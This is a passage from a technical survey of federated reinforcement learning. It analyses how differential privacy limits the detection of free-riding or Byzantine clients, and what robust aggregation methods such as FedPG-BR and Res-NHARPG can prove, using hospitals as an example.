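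If the updates change between rounds, however, each round adds one equation but also new unknowns. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where an honest agent sends a different gradient even when it repeats a round with the same policy. Subtraction then gives only a rough estimate. Detectors that use changing groups try to improve that estimate by combining many rounds.

So and colleagues also show how to prevent this privacy leak. Their method puts agents into fixed batches of $T$ that take part together or not at all, so the server can never isolate the sum of fewer than $T$ updates, even if no update ever changes. This reduces the number of participants per round and slows training. It also hides a free-rider within its batch, so preventing the leak removes a means of detecting free-riders.

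### How differential privacy limits a detector

Differential privacy permits some detection but puts a ceiling on it. Let $D$ be the data with a hospital's honest update, let $D'$ be the data with a fake one in its place, and let $E$ be the set of outputs that lead the detector to raise a flag. The false positive rate is $\alpha = P[h(D)\in E]$, and the detection rate is $P[h(D')\in E]$. If the whole update is the protected unit, $D$ and $D'$ differ in one unit. The definition of differential privacy then gives

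$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a false positive rate of 5% and a negligible $\delta$, the ceiling on the detection rate is $2.718 \times 0.05$, or 13.6%. If a server applies such a detector to 100 hospitals, ten of which are free-riders, it will flag on average 4.5 of the 90 honest hospitals and at most 1.4 of the ten free-riders, so more than three quarters of the hospitals it flags will be honest.

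A detector cannot escape by accepting more false alarms either. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state the limit as a pair of conditions, where $\beta$ is the share of fakes that the detector misses:

$$\alpha+e^{\varepsilon}\beta\ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\delta .$$

The condition on the right restates the ceiling above. The one on the left follows from swapping $D$ and $D'$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a detector that catches 95% of fakes must also flag at least 86% of honest hospitals.

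Kairouz and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent to differential privacy. If a detector did better than they allow, the system would not have its claimed level of privacy. More computing power or a smarter algorithm would not help, because further processing of a private output cannot make it reveal more.

Real detectors will usually perform worse than the upper bound, because the test in the proof can use full information about both the honest and the fake update and only has to decide which one produced the output. A server that monitors hospitals has neither update, and it must also allow for honest variation in the gradients on top of the privacy noise.

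The limit applies only to someone who sees nothing beyond the private output. Under central differential privacy, it therefore applies to outsiders and other agents but not to the server. Under local differential privacy, it applies to the server too. With secure aggregation and noise from every agent, both limits apply to the server, which cannot attribute anything to a particular agent within one round and sees only a noisy sum.

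The guarantee may not cover a dishonest agent that doesn't follow the procedure. A free-rider that clips an empty update and adds the required noise has the same protection as an honest agent. One that skips the noise loses that protection and may stand out, as may have happened in the FRIDA experiments. When the server clips the updates itself, the guarantee covers all of them, including malicious ones. Under secure aggregation the server cannot enforce clipping, so an oversized update may visibly change the sum, but the change still doesn't identify the sender.

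### The protected unit decides what stays hidden

The 13.6% ceiling applies to a fake update only if the system protects the agent's whole update. Many systems protect a smaller unit, such as one trajectory. In the hospital example, the guarantee then limits how well anyone can tell whether one patient's record is real, but it puts a much weaker limit on detecting a hospital that invents many records.

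To see how much less, change the trajectories one at a time. Let $D_0$ be the honest data and $D_k$ the data after $k$ changes. Each step can multiply the probability of a flag by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so, leaving out $\delta$,

$$P[h(D_k)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}P[h(D_{k-1})\in E]\;\le\;\cdots\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}P[h(D_0)\in E].$$

With a nonzero $\delta$, the bound also includes the term $\delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each trajectory and the false positive rate is 5%, the bound caps the detection rate at 5.5% for one invented patient and 13.6% for ten. For thirty, the cap exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits detection. The bound therefore gives a hospital that invents all 100 patients in its batch no protection from detection.

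If the bound is empty, this guarantee does not rule out detection, though detection may still fail. A system might therefore hide individual patients from the server while letting it identify a hospital that did no work. These aims conflict when the hospital's participation must itself be kept secret.

The ceiling also depends on how a system defines a single change. Some systems define it as replacing one record, others as adding or removing one. Under the latter definition, exchanging an honest update for a different one takes two changes, a removal and an addition, which raises the ceiling from 13.6% to 36.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 5% false positives. Exchanging an honest update for zero still counts as one change, because an update of zero has the same effect on a sum as a missing update.

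### Evidence builds up as privacy runs out

A free-rider that cheats in every round gives the detector more evidence each time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per round and a 5% false-positive rate, adding up the $\varepsilon$ values raises the upper bound on the detection rate from 13.6% after one round to 36.9% after two. After three rounds the bound is $e^3 \times 0.05 = 1.004$, which is above 100% and so no longer limits detection.

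Part of this increase comes from loose accounting. For a total $\varepsilon$ of 3, the pair of conditions from Kairouz and colleagues lowers the ceiling to 95%. They also derive the exact ceiling for repeated use, which is 47% after three rounds.

A simple case shows where that number comes from. Suppose each round gives the server one clue, "honest" or "fake", which is correct with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73.1%. This is the most informative clue that $\varepsilon = 1$ allows. After three rounds, all three clues are "fake" for 39.1% of free-riders and 1.9% of honest agents. The detector flags all of those agents and enough randomly chosen agents with two "fake" clues to bring its false positive rate up to 5%. It then detects 47% of free-riders. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, by Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), extends exact calculations of this kind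 to systems that satisfy several differential privacy guarantees at once.

For Gaussian noise there is a more convenient scale. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure privacy by a single number $\mu$. A system satisfies the guarantee if telling $D$ from $D'$ is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves produced a single number, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centers are $\mu$ apart. At a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the ceiling is

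$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\Phi\big(\mu-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. For 5% false positives, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645. With $\mu = 0.5$, the ceiling is therefore $\Phi(-1.145)$, or 12.6%.

Over $n$ rounds, the effect of cheating can grow to $n$ times its size in one round, while independent noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Therefore, $n$ rounds with the same $\mu$ have a combined value of $\mu\sqrt n$. The table shows this for a free-rider that cheats in every round, with $\mu = 0.5$ per round and an overall false positive rate of 5%.

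| Rounds | Combined $\mu$ | Ceiling on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 26.0% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 44.2% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 63.9% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 91.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe a $\mu$ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. At a $\mu$ high enough for a detector to catch nine in ten free-riders, the system no longer hides the honest hospitals' updates either.

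A designer can prevent this by fixing the privacy budget for the whole of training. To keep the combined $\mu$ at 0.5 over 16 rounds, each round needs a $\mu$ of 0.125 and therefore four times as much noise. The ceiling then stays at 12.6% however the detector combines the rounds. An agent can also limit the evidence by cheating less often. If it cheats in only four of 16 rounds at $\mu = 0.5$, the ceiling is 26.0%, even if the detector examines exactly those four.

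The same scale applies to groups of trajectories. Dong and colleagues prove that a guarantee of $\mu$ for one record becomes $k\mu$ for $k$ records, and *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) generalizes the Gaussian guarantee to other protected units. With $\mu = 0.05$ per trajectory, the detection ceiling is 12.6% for ten invented patients and above 99.9% for 100. These figures assume the worst case for the hospital, in which every invented patient pushes the gradient in the same direction. If the 100 changes pointed in unrelated directions, their total effect would be only about ten times that of one change, and even an ideal detector would catch only 12.6%.

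Reinforcement learning has an advantage here. If agents use each trajectory only once, as in the method of Rio and colleagues, a long training run could in principle reveal a persistent free-rider without using up any patient's privacy budget. This fails for patients who return often, because each stay reveals a little more about the same person.

*Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the hypothesis-testing approach to protect records in federated learning, but the same arithmetic applies to catching dishonest agents.

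### Why noise from each agent increases a dishonest agent's influence

Noise can also increase the damage an undetected agent does. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attacker who inserts false data and relies on the privacy noise to escape notice, and derives an upper limit on the size of such insertions. With Gaussian noise and a 5% false positive rate, a detector catches a shift of one standard deviation of the noise at most 26% of the time. If that standard deviation doubles, a shift twice as large is just as hard to catch.

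The problem is worse under local differential privacy, where each agent randomizes its own message. As Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, each message may depend only weakly on the agent's data, so the server has to amplify the messages to recover the signal. This also amplifies any message that an agent made up.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents holds a private value of +1 or −1, recording, for example, whether early medication worked better than late medication. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an agent reports its true value with probability 62% and the opposite value otherwise. The average report is 0.245 times the average true value, so the server multiplies it by 4.08. If half the agents hold each value, the correct answer is 0, and the server should receive about 500 reports of each value.

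Suppose that 50 agents ignore the procedure and always report +1. The other 950 send about 475 reports of +1, which brings the total number of +1 reports to 525. The average message is 0.05, and the server's estimate is 0.20. If the 50 agents had lied about their values but then randomized them as required, the estimate would have been 0.05, so skipping the randomization makes them about four times as influential.

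The server can't correct for this, because an honest population in which 602 of the 1,000 agents hold +1 would also produce about 525 reports of +1. No single message looks wrong either, since honest agents send both values. Cheu and colleagues prove that every one-round protocol with local differential privacy has this weakness. If $m$ of $n$ agents are dishonest, lying about their data can shift an average by about $m/n$, while choosing their messages freely can shift it by about

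$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The proof requires at least 931 agents, with at most one in eight dishonest, so it applies better to a federation of phones than to one of ten hospitals.

The result also covers averages of gradients with limited length, which the server computes in each round. The best protocols keep the manipulation of this average close to $m/(\varepsilon n)$, regardless of the number of parameters, so a share of dishonest clients on the order of $\varepsilon$ is enough to make the average useless. For other tasks, the influence also grows with the size of the problem. When the server estimates how often each of $d$ possible values occurs, dishonest clients can shift the estimate about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ times as far as they could by lying about their data.

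How much damage dishonest agents can do still depends heavily on the protocol. Cheu and colleagues find that the simplest way to estimate those frequencies lets dishonest agents do about $\sqrt d$ times more damage than necessary. They also find that some well-known protocols are easy to manipulate even though they are as accurate as any when everyone is honest. The more resistant protocols generally compress each agent's report to a single bit, which limits what a dishonest agent can send.

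Adding Gaussian noise to whole updates has a similar drawback. In the earlier example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a clipping limit of $S$, the noise is about $9.7\,S$ per coordinate. An honest noised update for a policy with 10,000 parameters is then about $970\,S$ long, although the gradient inside it is no longer than $S$. A length check that accepts honest agents must also accept deliberately crafted updates hundreds of times longer than any clipped gradient. When a trusted server does the clipping, it cuts every such update back to $S$ before adding noise.

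The theorem covers protocols in which each agent sends one message. Federated training takes many rounds, so the theorem does not establish how much influence an agent can keep throughout training. Over many rounds, an agent that always gives the same answer could be exposed, since at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ fewer than one in 100 honest agents would report +1 ten times in a row. Cheu and colleagues recommend either enforcing correct randomization, for instance by having devices prove which software they run, or using cryptography to reproduce the effect of a trusted server.

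### Limits that another design can avoid

No detector can extract more information from a sum or a differentially private output than it contains, but designers can decide what else the server receives. In *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024), the server learns the combined update and a trust score for each agent. The score measures how closely the agent's update aligns with one the server computed from its own small, clean dataset. It is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or 0 if that cosine is negative. The agents calculate this alignment using secret sharing, which splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing individually.

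Mai and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing else about individual updates, as long as fewer agents than a set threshold collude with it. The equal-sums argument then applies only to sets of updates that have the same combined result and the same trust scores. In the example with updates of 6, 6 and 0, hospital 3 would receive a score of 0 and stand out.

But a score of 0 does not prove that a hospital did no work, because an honest hospital with unusual patients may send an update that points away from the server's. A fake update that happens to point in the server's direction also scores well. In reinforcement learning, a server without patients of its own would also need a simulator to compute a reference update.

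A federation can also let a trusted server see every update and protect the agents only from outsiders. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits healthcare and finance, where the server may be an intermediary with legal responsibilities. The server examines each update, combines them with a robust rule and only then adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers each honest agent's entire dataset but deliberately excludes Byzantine agents. The server can therefore investigate a hospital it suspects, but other hospitals cannot use the published policy to check its conclusions.

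Detection is limited even when the server sees every update in full. Xiang and colleagues observe that if all honest agents had the same gradient, any agent that deviated would be easy to spot. When honest agents differ, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest agent with unusual data. For supervised learning on fixed datasets, they prove a lower bound on the error that dishonest agents can cause, even without any privacy constraint. In reinforcement learning, an honest hospital whose returns all equal the baseline sends a zero update, which the server cannot distinguish from a free-rider's zero update in a single round.

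## What can be proved about learning despite undetected agents

A server that cannot tell a free-rider's zero update from an honest one may still train a good policy. Robust aggregation limits how far a minority of updates can move the policy, so the server does not have to identify who sent them. A proof has to show that their remaining influence is small enough for learning to succeed.

FedPG-BR, which Fan and colleagues published in 2021, was the first federated reinforcement learning method with such a proof. It tolerates Byzantine agents if they make up less than half of the federation, but it relies on a trusted server that sees every gradient.

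### Why reinforcement learning makes the proof harder

Similar proofs already existed for supervised learning, but they do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Trajectories depend on the policy, so those collected under an earlier policy give a biased estimate of the new policy's gradient. The expected return can also have many peaks and flat regions, so the proof shows only that training reaches a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be the best policy.

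Policy gradients also vary greatly from batch to batch. Suppose a policy has one parameter, and each trajectory contributes +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. The true gradient is 0.2, but an average over 64 trajectories has a standard deviation of 0.12, so about 4% of honest agents will send a gradient with the wrong sign. Colluding agents can push further in a common direction without standing out when honest agents' gradients differ more from each other.

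### How FedPG-BR filters gradients

FedPG-BR assumes a known limit $\sigma$ on how far the gradient of any single trajectory can lie from the true gradient. Each of the $K$ agents averages $B$ trajectories, so honest averages cluster more tightly than that. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any two honest averages lie no further apart than

$$\text{threshold} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V = 2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

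Here $\delta$ is the chance that the honest gradients fail to cluster, not the privacy parameter. The server then filters the gradients as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of gradients and makes a shortlist of those that lie within the threshold of more than half of all gradients, counting themselves.
2. It averages the shortlist and picks the gradient on it that is closest to this average. This is the central gradient.
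3. It keeps every gradient within the threshold of the central one and averages them.
4. If it has kept fewer gradients than there should be honest agents, it starts again with a threshold of $2\sigma$, which the distance between two honest gradients can never exceed.

Byzantine agents are in the minority, so every gradient on the shortlist must be close to at least one honest gradient. This limits how far the central gradient, and any other gradient the server keeps, can be from the true gradient.

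Fan and colleagues also state that the filter never removes an honest gradient, but their proof wrongly assumes that the central gradient is as close to the true gradient as an honest one is. Suppose the true gradient is 0, the threshold is 2 and honest gradients lie between −1 and 1. Five honest agents send 1 and a sixth sends −1, while four Byzantine agents send 3, 3, 3 and 1.44. All ten gradients make the shortlist, and their average is 1.44. The server therefore picks the Byzantine 1.44 as the central gradient and drops the honest −1, which lies 2.44 away. An earlier filter for supervised learning avoided this by keeping gradients within twice the threshold, but it also let worse ones through. The gap weakens the constants in the guarantee rather than the idea behind it, but even an idealized filter can exclude an honest hospital.

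### Why a zero update can pass

With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 64$, $V$ is 11.98 and the threshold is about $0.87\,\sigma$. A zero update passes whenever the central gradient is shorter than this threshold. This happens near convergence, when the true gradient approaches zero but trajectories still differ from one another.

It can also happen much earlier. In the one-parameter example, the gradient estimate from a single trajectory can differ from the true gradient by up to 1.2, so $\sigma = 1.2$ and the threshold is 1.04. An honest average has length at most 1, so a zero update always passes if the central gradient is honest. An update of −0.2, which has the right size but the wrong sign, will nearly always pass too.

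The convergence theorem requires $\delta$ to be at most $1/(5KB)$, or about 0.0003 here, which loosens the filter further by raising the threshold to $1.18\,\sigma$. Fan and colleagues used $\delta = 0.6$ in their experiments, which tightens the filter but guarantees only a 40% chance that the honest gradients cluster as assumed.

A few free-riders do little harm to the shared policy, because a zero update mainly shortens the step and is almost correct near convergence. But passing the filter is not evidence that an agent did any work, so a free-rider can keep sending zeros indefinitely.

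If free-riding spreads, however, learning can stall even without malicious agents. For example, if six of ten agents send zero, the zeros form the majority cluster and the central gradient is zero. The server then discards any honest gradient longer than the threshold.

### The server's own trajectories

After filtering, the server takes several small steps instead of one large one. At each step it samples $b$ trajectories in its own copy of the environment and uses them to correct the agents' average gradient $\bar g$, which becomes outdated as the policy moves:

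$$v_n = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n) - w_j\, g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big] + \bar g .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\theta_n$ is the current one, and $g(\tau_j\mid\theta)$ is the gradient computed from trajectory $\tau_j$. The bracket estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the round began. The weight $w_j$ is the probability of the trajectory under $\theta_0$ divided by its probability under $\theta_n$. It is needed because the server samples from $\theta_n$.

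These weights can become extreme. Suppose a patient stays 72 hours, and the new policy gives each hour's recorded treatment a probability of 0.6 where the old one gave it 0.5. The weight is $(0.5/0.6)^{72}$, or about two millionths. The proof has to assume that the variance of the weights stays below a fixed limit.

The server draws the number of steps at random, with an average of $B/b$, so it collects about $B$ trajectories per round, as many as each agent does. For hospitals, the server's trajectories would all have to come from a simulator.

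### What the guarantee promises

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return, $J^*$ its maximum, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the share of Byzantine agents. Fan and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the gradient at the end of training:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Psi\,[J^*-J(\theta_0)]}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-p)^2KB} + \frac{96\,p^2\sigma^2V}{(1-p)^2B},$$

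where $\theta_0$ is now the initial policy and $\Psi$ depends on how smoothly the return varies with the parameters. The first term shrinks with more rounds of training. The second comes from honest randomness and shrinks as agents join. The third is the price of Byzantine agents. It depends on their share rather than their number, so a federation that doubles in size while 30% of its members remain Byzantine does not reduce it.

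The constants in the bound are large. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and 64 trajectories each, the third term is about $6.1\,\sigma^2$, and a later correction to the proof multiplies the whole bound by four. In the one-parameter example, this term alone is 8.8, although the squared gradient can never exceed 1. Even without the correction, reducing the term to $0.1\,\sigma^2$ would take about 5,500 trajectories per agent in every round. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but doesn't guarantee that ten hospitals would learn anything useful. In simulated control tasks with three Byzantine agents out of ten, the method did much better than this worst case.

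The guarantee also requires an honest majority among the agents that take part in each round. If three of ten agents are Byzantine and the server picks three agents at random each round, the Byzantine agents will have a majority in 18% of rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that clipping the differences between successive gradients can provide robustness when only some agents take part, but the proof does not cover reinforcement learning.

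### How privacy undermines the assumptions

The filter needs the distance between every pair of gradients, so the server cannot run it under secure aggregation without a cryptographic protocol that computes these distances from the hidden updates.

If each agent adds noise to its update, the server can still see the individual updates, but the noise mostly determines the distances between them. In the earlier example with 100 trajectories, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a clipping limit of $S$, the noise in each agent's update had a length of about $9.7\,S$, which puts two honest updates about $13.7\,S$ apart. Since clipping keeps $\sigma$ at or below $2S$, even the wider threshold of $2\sigma$ is at most $4S$. No update therefore has enough neighbors to make the shortlist, and the server cannot choose a central gradient.

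Raising the threshold to about $14\,S$ would let the honest updates through again. But a Byzantine agent could then send an update $14\,S$ from the central one and move the average of ten updates by up to $1.4\,S$, which is more than the length of the longest honest gradient. If the agent pushes in the same direction every round, its effect accumulates, while the privacy noise partly cancels out.

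The server also has to know $\sigma$. In the experiments, it ranged from 0.06 for balancing a pole to 0.9 for a running robot, so a value from one task can be badly wrong for another. The server accepts harmful gradients if the value is too large and rejects honest ones if it is too small. Fan and colleagues suggest that the server estimate $\sigma$, but for that it again needs its own trajectories or a close look at the agents' updates.

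Finally, FedPG-BR assumes that all agents act in identical copies of one environment. Hospitals with different patients violate this assumption, so the server may reject an honest hospital, and more data can make this more likely. Suppose one hospital's expected gradient lies $0.5\,\sigma$ from everyone else's. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 64 trajectories per agent, the threshold is $0.87\,\sigma$ and the hospital usually passes. With 1,024 trajectories, the threshold falls to $0.22\,\sigma$ and the server rejects the hospital in nearly every round. To check whether the difference comes from the hospital's patients, the server would need information about them that the privacy protections withhold.

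### Reaching the best policy despite adversaries

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) remove two of these requirements in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*. They object that sampling on the server can leak data and that nobody can verify the limit on the weights in practice. Their method, Res-NHARPG, uses neither, and its guarantee is stronger because it bounds the gap to the best possible return rather than the length of the gradient.

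Each agent keeps a running estimate $d_t$ of the gradient and updates it in round $t$ by

$$d_t = \Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\big(d_{t-1}+v_t\big)+\frac1t\,g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is a new gradient from one trajectory, and $v_t$ estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the last round. The agent computes $v_t$ from a second trajectory, using the curvature of the return. This keeps old information usable after the policy changes. The error in $d_t$ is an average of $t$ separate errors, so it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. The honest agents' estimates therefore move closer together as training continues.

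The server combines the estimates with a robust rule and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. Zero updates that only shorten the average therefore no longer slow learning, but the federation still loses the data free-riders should have contributed.

The proof covers any rule whose result lies no further from the honest average than $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest updates. With $f$ Byzantine agents among $K$, and $f < K/2$, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most

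$$J^*-J(\theta_T)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{e_\pi}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{KT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log T}{T}}\right).$$

The first term reflects how well this type of policy can represent the best behavior. The error $e_\pi$ is small for rich neural networks, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The other two terms vanish with enough training, so adversaries slow learning without stopping it.

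The slowdown depends on $\lambda$. The table applies the known upper limits on $\lambda$ to a policy with 10,000 parameters.

| Rule | What the server does | $\lambda$, 3 of 10 Byzantine | $\lambda$, 10 of 100 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | Averages the most compact group of $K-f$ updates | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 2.27 | 2.11 |
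| Mean around the median | Averages the $K-f$ values of each parameter nearest the median | 4.54 | 4.22 |
| Median | Takes the median of each parameter | 3.78 | 10.54 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its neighbors | 2.32 | 2.06 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 2.11 | 2.01 |

The number of trajectories each agent needs grows with $1/K + \lambda^2\log K$. With minimum diameter averaging, adding agents speeds up learning proportionally as long as the number of adversaries grows no faster than $\sqrt K$. The rule has to search all possible groups of agents. Ten hospitals form only 120 groups of seven, but the number soon becomes unmanageable in larger federations.

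Ganesh and colleagues describe the trimmed mean and the mean around the median as equally good in this respect and requiring much less computation. That holds when the number of agents is large compared with the number of parameters. For 100 agents and 10,000 parameters, $\lambda^2$ for the trimmed mean is 4.4, while $1/K$ is 0.01, so the bound guarantees almost no benefit from adding agents. The claim that the best rules are optimal also depends on a lower limit for a simpler optimization problem, which Ganesh and colleagues expect to hold for policy gradients but do not prove.

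The server still needs access to every estimate and an upper limit on the number of Byzantine agents, and the environments still have to be identical. The proof also requires every change in the parameters to noticeably affect the policy's choices, which may not hold for a large network with redundant parameters.

### The cost of combining robustness with differential privacy

Differential privacy deliberately adds the kind of spread in which harmful updates can hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated how much this costs in supervised learning. In their setting, each of $K$ agents holds $m$ records, the protected unit is one record, and the model has $d$ parameters. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about the records, so the agents add the noise themselves. They prove that, in the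 worst case, no algorithm can achieve an error below the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2Km^2}\;+\;p\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}\;+\;p\,G^2 ,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The error is the amount by which the honest agents' average loss exceeds its minimum. As before, $p$ is the Byzantine share, and $G$ measures heterogeneity as the typical distance between one honest agent's gradient and the honest average.

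The first term measures how much privacy alone degrades learning. It falls as agents join, because their noise partly cancels, and as each agent contributes more records. The last term measures how much robustness alone degrades learning. It does not shrink with more records or weaker privacy, because adversaries can always hide in the differences between honest agents.

The middle term, in which the noise and the Byzantine share are multiplied, is the extra error from having both. To derive it, Allouah and colleagues consider one agent with unknown data, $f$ agents whose records are all −1, and the remaining agents, whose records are all +1. The server does not know which $K-f$ agents are honest, so its answer must be acceptable for every group of that size. The answer must therefore reflect the one agent's data to some extent, and privacy limits how accurately it can reflect that data.

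The ratio of the first term to the middle one is $d/f$. With $d = 10{,}000$ parameters and $f = 3$ Byzantine agents, the error from privacy alone is more than 3,000 times the extra error from combining privacy with robustness. For large models, the conflict between privacy and robustness can therefore be a small part of the total error.

But this depends on the aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues reach the lower limit, up to a logarithmic factor, with a rule that averages the $K-f$ updates chosen to minimize their largest spread in any one direction. Privacy noise adds a little in each of $d$ directions, so an update becomes very long while the spread in any one direction stays modest. Rules that measure total distance, or treat each parameter separately, have known guarantees that are worse by a factor of $d$. Under those guarantees, the combined term is $f$ times the error from privacy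 alone instead of a tiny fraction of it.

The better rule takes a lot of computation because it examines every possible group and does work that grows with $d^3$ for each one. With 30 Byzantine agents among 100, there are about $3\times10^{25}$ groups. The result also holds only under narrow conditions. The proof of the lower limit requires very strong privacy, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.026 for ten agents with 100 records each. The matching upper limit allows ordinary values of $\varepsilon$ but applies to strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upward in every direction. Expected returns in reinforcement learning generally lack this shape.

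Allouah and colleagues note that privacy and robustness can help each other if the agents trust the server and only the finished model needs protection. The two conflict in their theorem because the agents also hide their data from the server.

### Weaker assumptions, but a larger combined cost

The 2023 algorithm also relies on the assumption that the length of every gradient stays below a fixed limit, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. They require only that the loss be smooth and that extreme gradient errors be rare. The loss may have many low points, as in neural networks.

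In their method, agents clip and add noise to the difference between their current gradient estimate and an earlier one, instead of the gradient itself. The server adds only a small part of each noisy difference to its record for that agent, so the noise accumulates slowly. With high probability, the average squared gradient over the course of training is at most of the order of $\Delta_0\,(R+R^{2/3})$, where

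$$R=\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{K-f}}+\sqrt{c\,p}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{c\,p}\,.$$

$\Delta_0$ depends on the starting point, the heterogeneity at that point and the randomness of the gradients, and $c$ describes the quality of the robust rule. The three parts of $R$ again represent privacy, the combination of privacy and robustness, and robustness. The middle part is the product of a privacy factor and a Byzantine factor, and unlike its counterpart in the trilemma, it grows with the number of parameters.

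Adding agents reduces the privacy part but not the combined part. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and 30% Byzantine agents, the privacy part falls from 76 to 7.6 when the federation grows from 10 agents to 1,000, while the combined part stays at 110. These values are too large to guarantee any learning, because the squared gradient is at most of the order of $\Delta_0$ when training starts. For the combined part to fall below 1, the Byzantine fraction $p$ would have to be less than $\varepsilon^2/d$, or one agent in 40,000. The theorem weakens the assumptions, but it doesn't show that private, robust training would work for a policy of this size.

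### Protecting an agent's whole contribution

Both of these results protect one record at a time. Xiang and colleagues, whose design lets a trusted server see every update, protect each honest agent's entire dataset. They prove that the expected squared gradient is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

$$p\,G^2+(1+p)\,\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(K-f)^2}\,.$$

Here $\delta$ is again the privacy parameter. The number of records per agent does not appear because, in the worst case, all of an agent's records are copies of one another. A hospital therefore cannot offset the noise by treating more patients. Only adding honest agents helps, and the term falls with the square of their number.

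The Byzantine share $p$ multiplies the privacy term by $1+p$, which adds less than 50% because $p$ is below one half. Byzantine agents also reduce the number of honest contributions that can hide one another. With 1,000 agents, 10,000 parameters, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the privacy term is about $0.46\,G^2$ if everyone is honest and $1.02\,G^2$ if 250 agents are Byzantine, leaving out the unknown constant. The problem is more manageable for a federation of phones, which can have many agents, than for one of ten hospitals.

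The ByzULDP algorithm uses a trimmed mean and adds noise to the result. Replacing one honest agent's update can change a trimmed mean more than it would change a plain average, so the algorithm's formula requires more noise, about 2.2 times as much when a quarter of the agents are Byzantine. To compensate, the server first blends each agent's message with the previous noisy result. If that result gets a weight of 90%, the differences between agents' messages shrink tenfold, and so does the noise needed to hide any one agent's message.

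ByzULDP comes close to the lower bound for strongly convex losses, but a gap remains for losses with many local minima. The analysis also brings back the fixed limit on gradient length and covers only one gradient step per agent in each round.

Trusting the server makes a large difference to the combined term. When a model has more parameters than there are agents, Xiang and colleagues find that the combined term in their bound is smaller by a factor of $K$, or 1,000 in this example, than in the bound of an earlier method that protects whole agents without a trusted server. This compares two algorithms, so a better method without a trusted server might narrow the gap.

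### Does any of this hold for reinforcement learning?

FedPG-BR and Res-NHARPG have proven guarantees for reinforcement learning, but neither includes differential privacy. The proofs that combine privacy with robustness are for supervised learning. None of the ten methods that Islamov and colleagues compare is for reinforcement learning, and no proof combining privacy with robustness appears to have been published for it.

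Islamov and colleagues' convergence theorem may be the easiest to adapt. Fan and colleagues show that, with bounded rewards and suitably smooth policies, the expected return is smooth and the gradient of any one trajectory has a limited length. These are essentially the conditions the theorem requires.

Proving privacy would need more care because, unlike in supervised learning, replacing one patient's record affects other records. The replacement changes the policy, which changes the treatments that later patients receive and therefore their records. A proof would have to account for these changes while Byzantine agents also influence the policy.

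## Experiments on malicious updates when the server sees each one

The convergence proofs for federated reinforcement learning assume that all agents have identical environments and that honest gradients stay close together. In practice, agents are less alike, so a malicious update can be hard to recognize even when no privacy technique hides it. Several reinforcement learning experiments show how well detection works when the server receives every update in full.

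### How much honest agents differ

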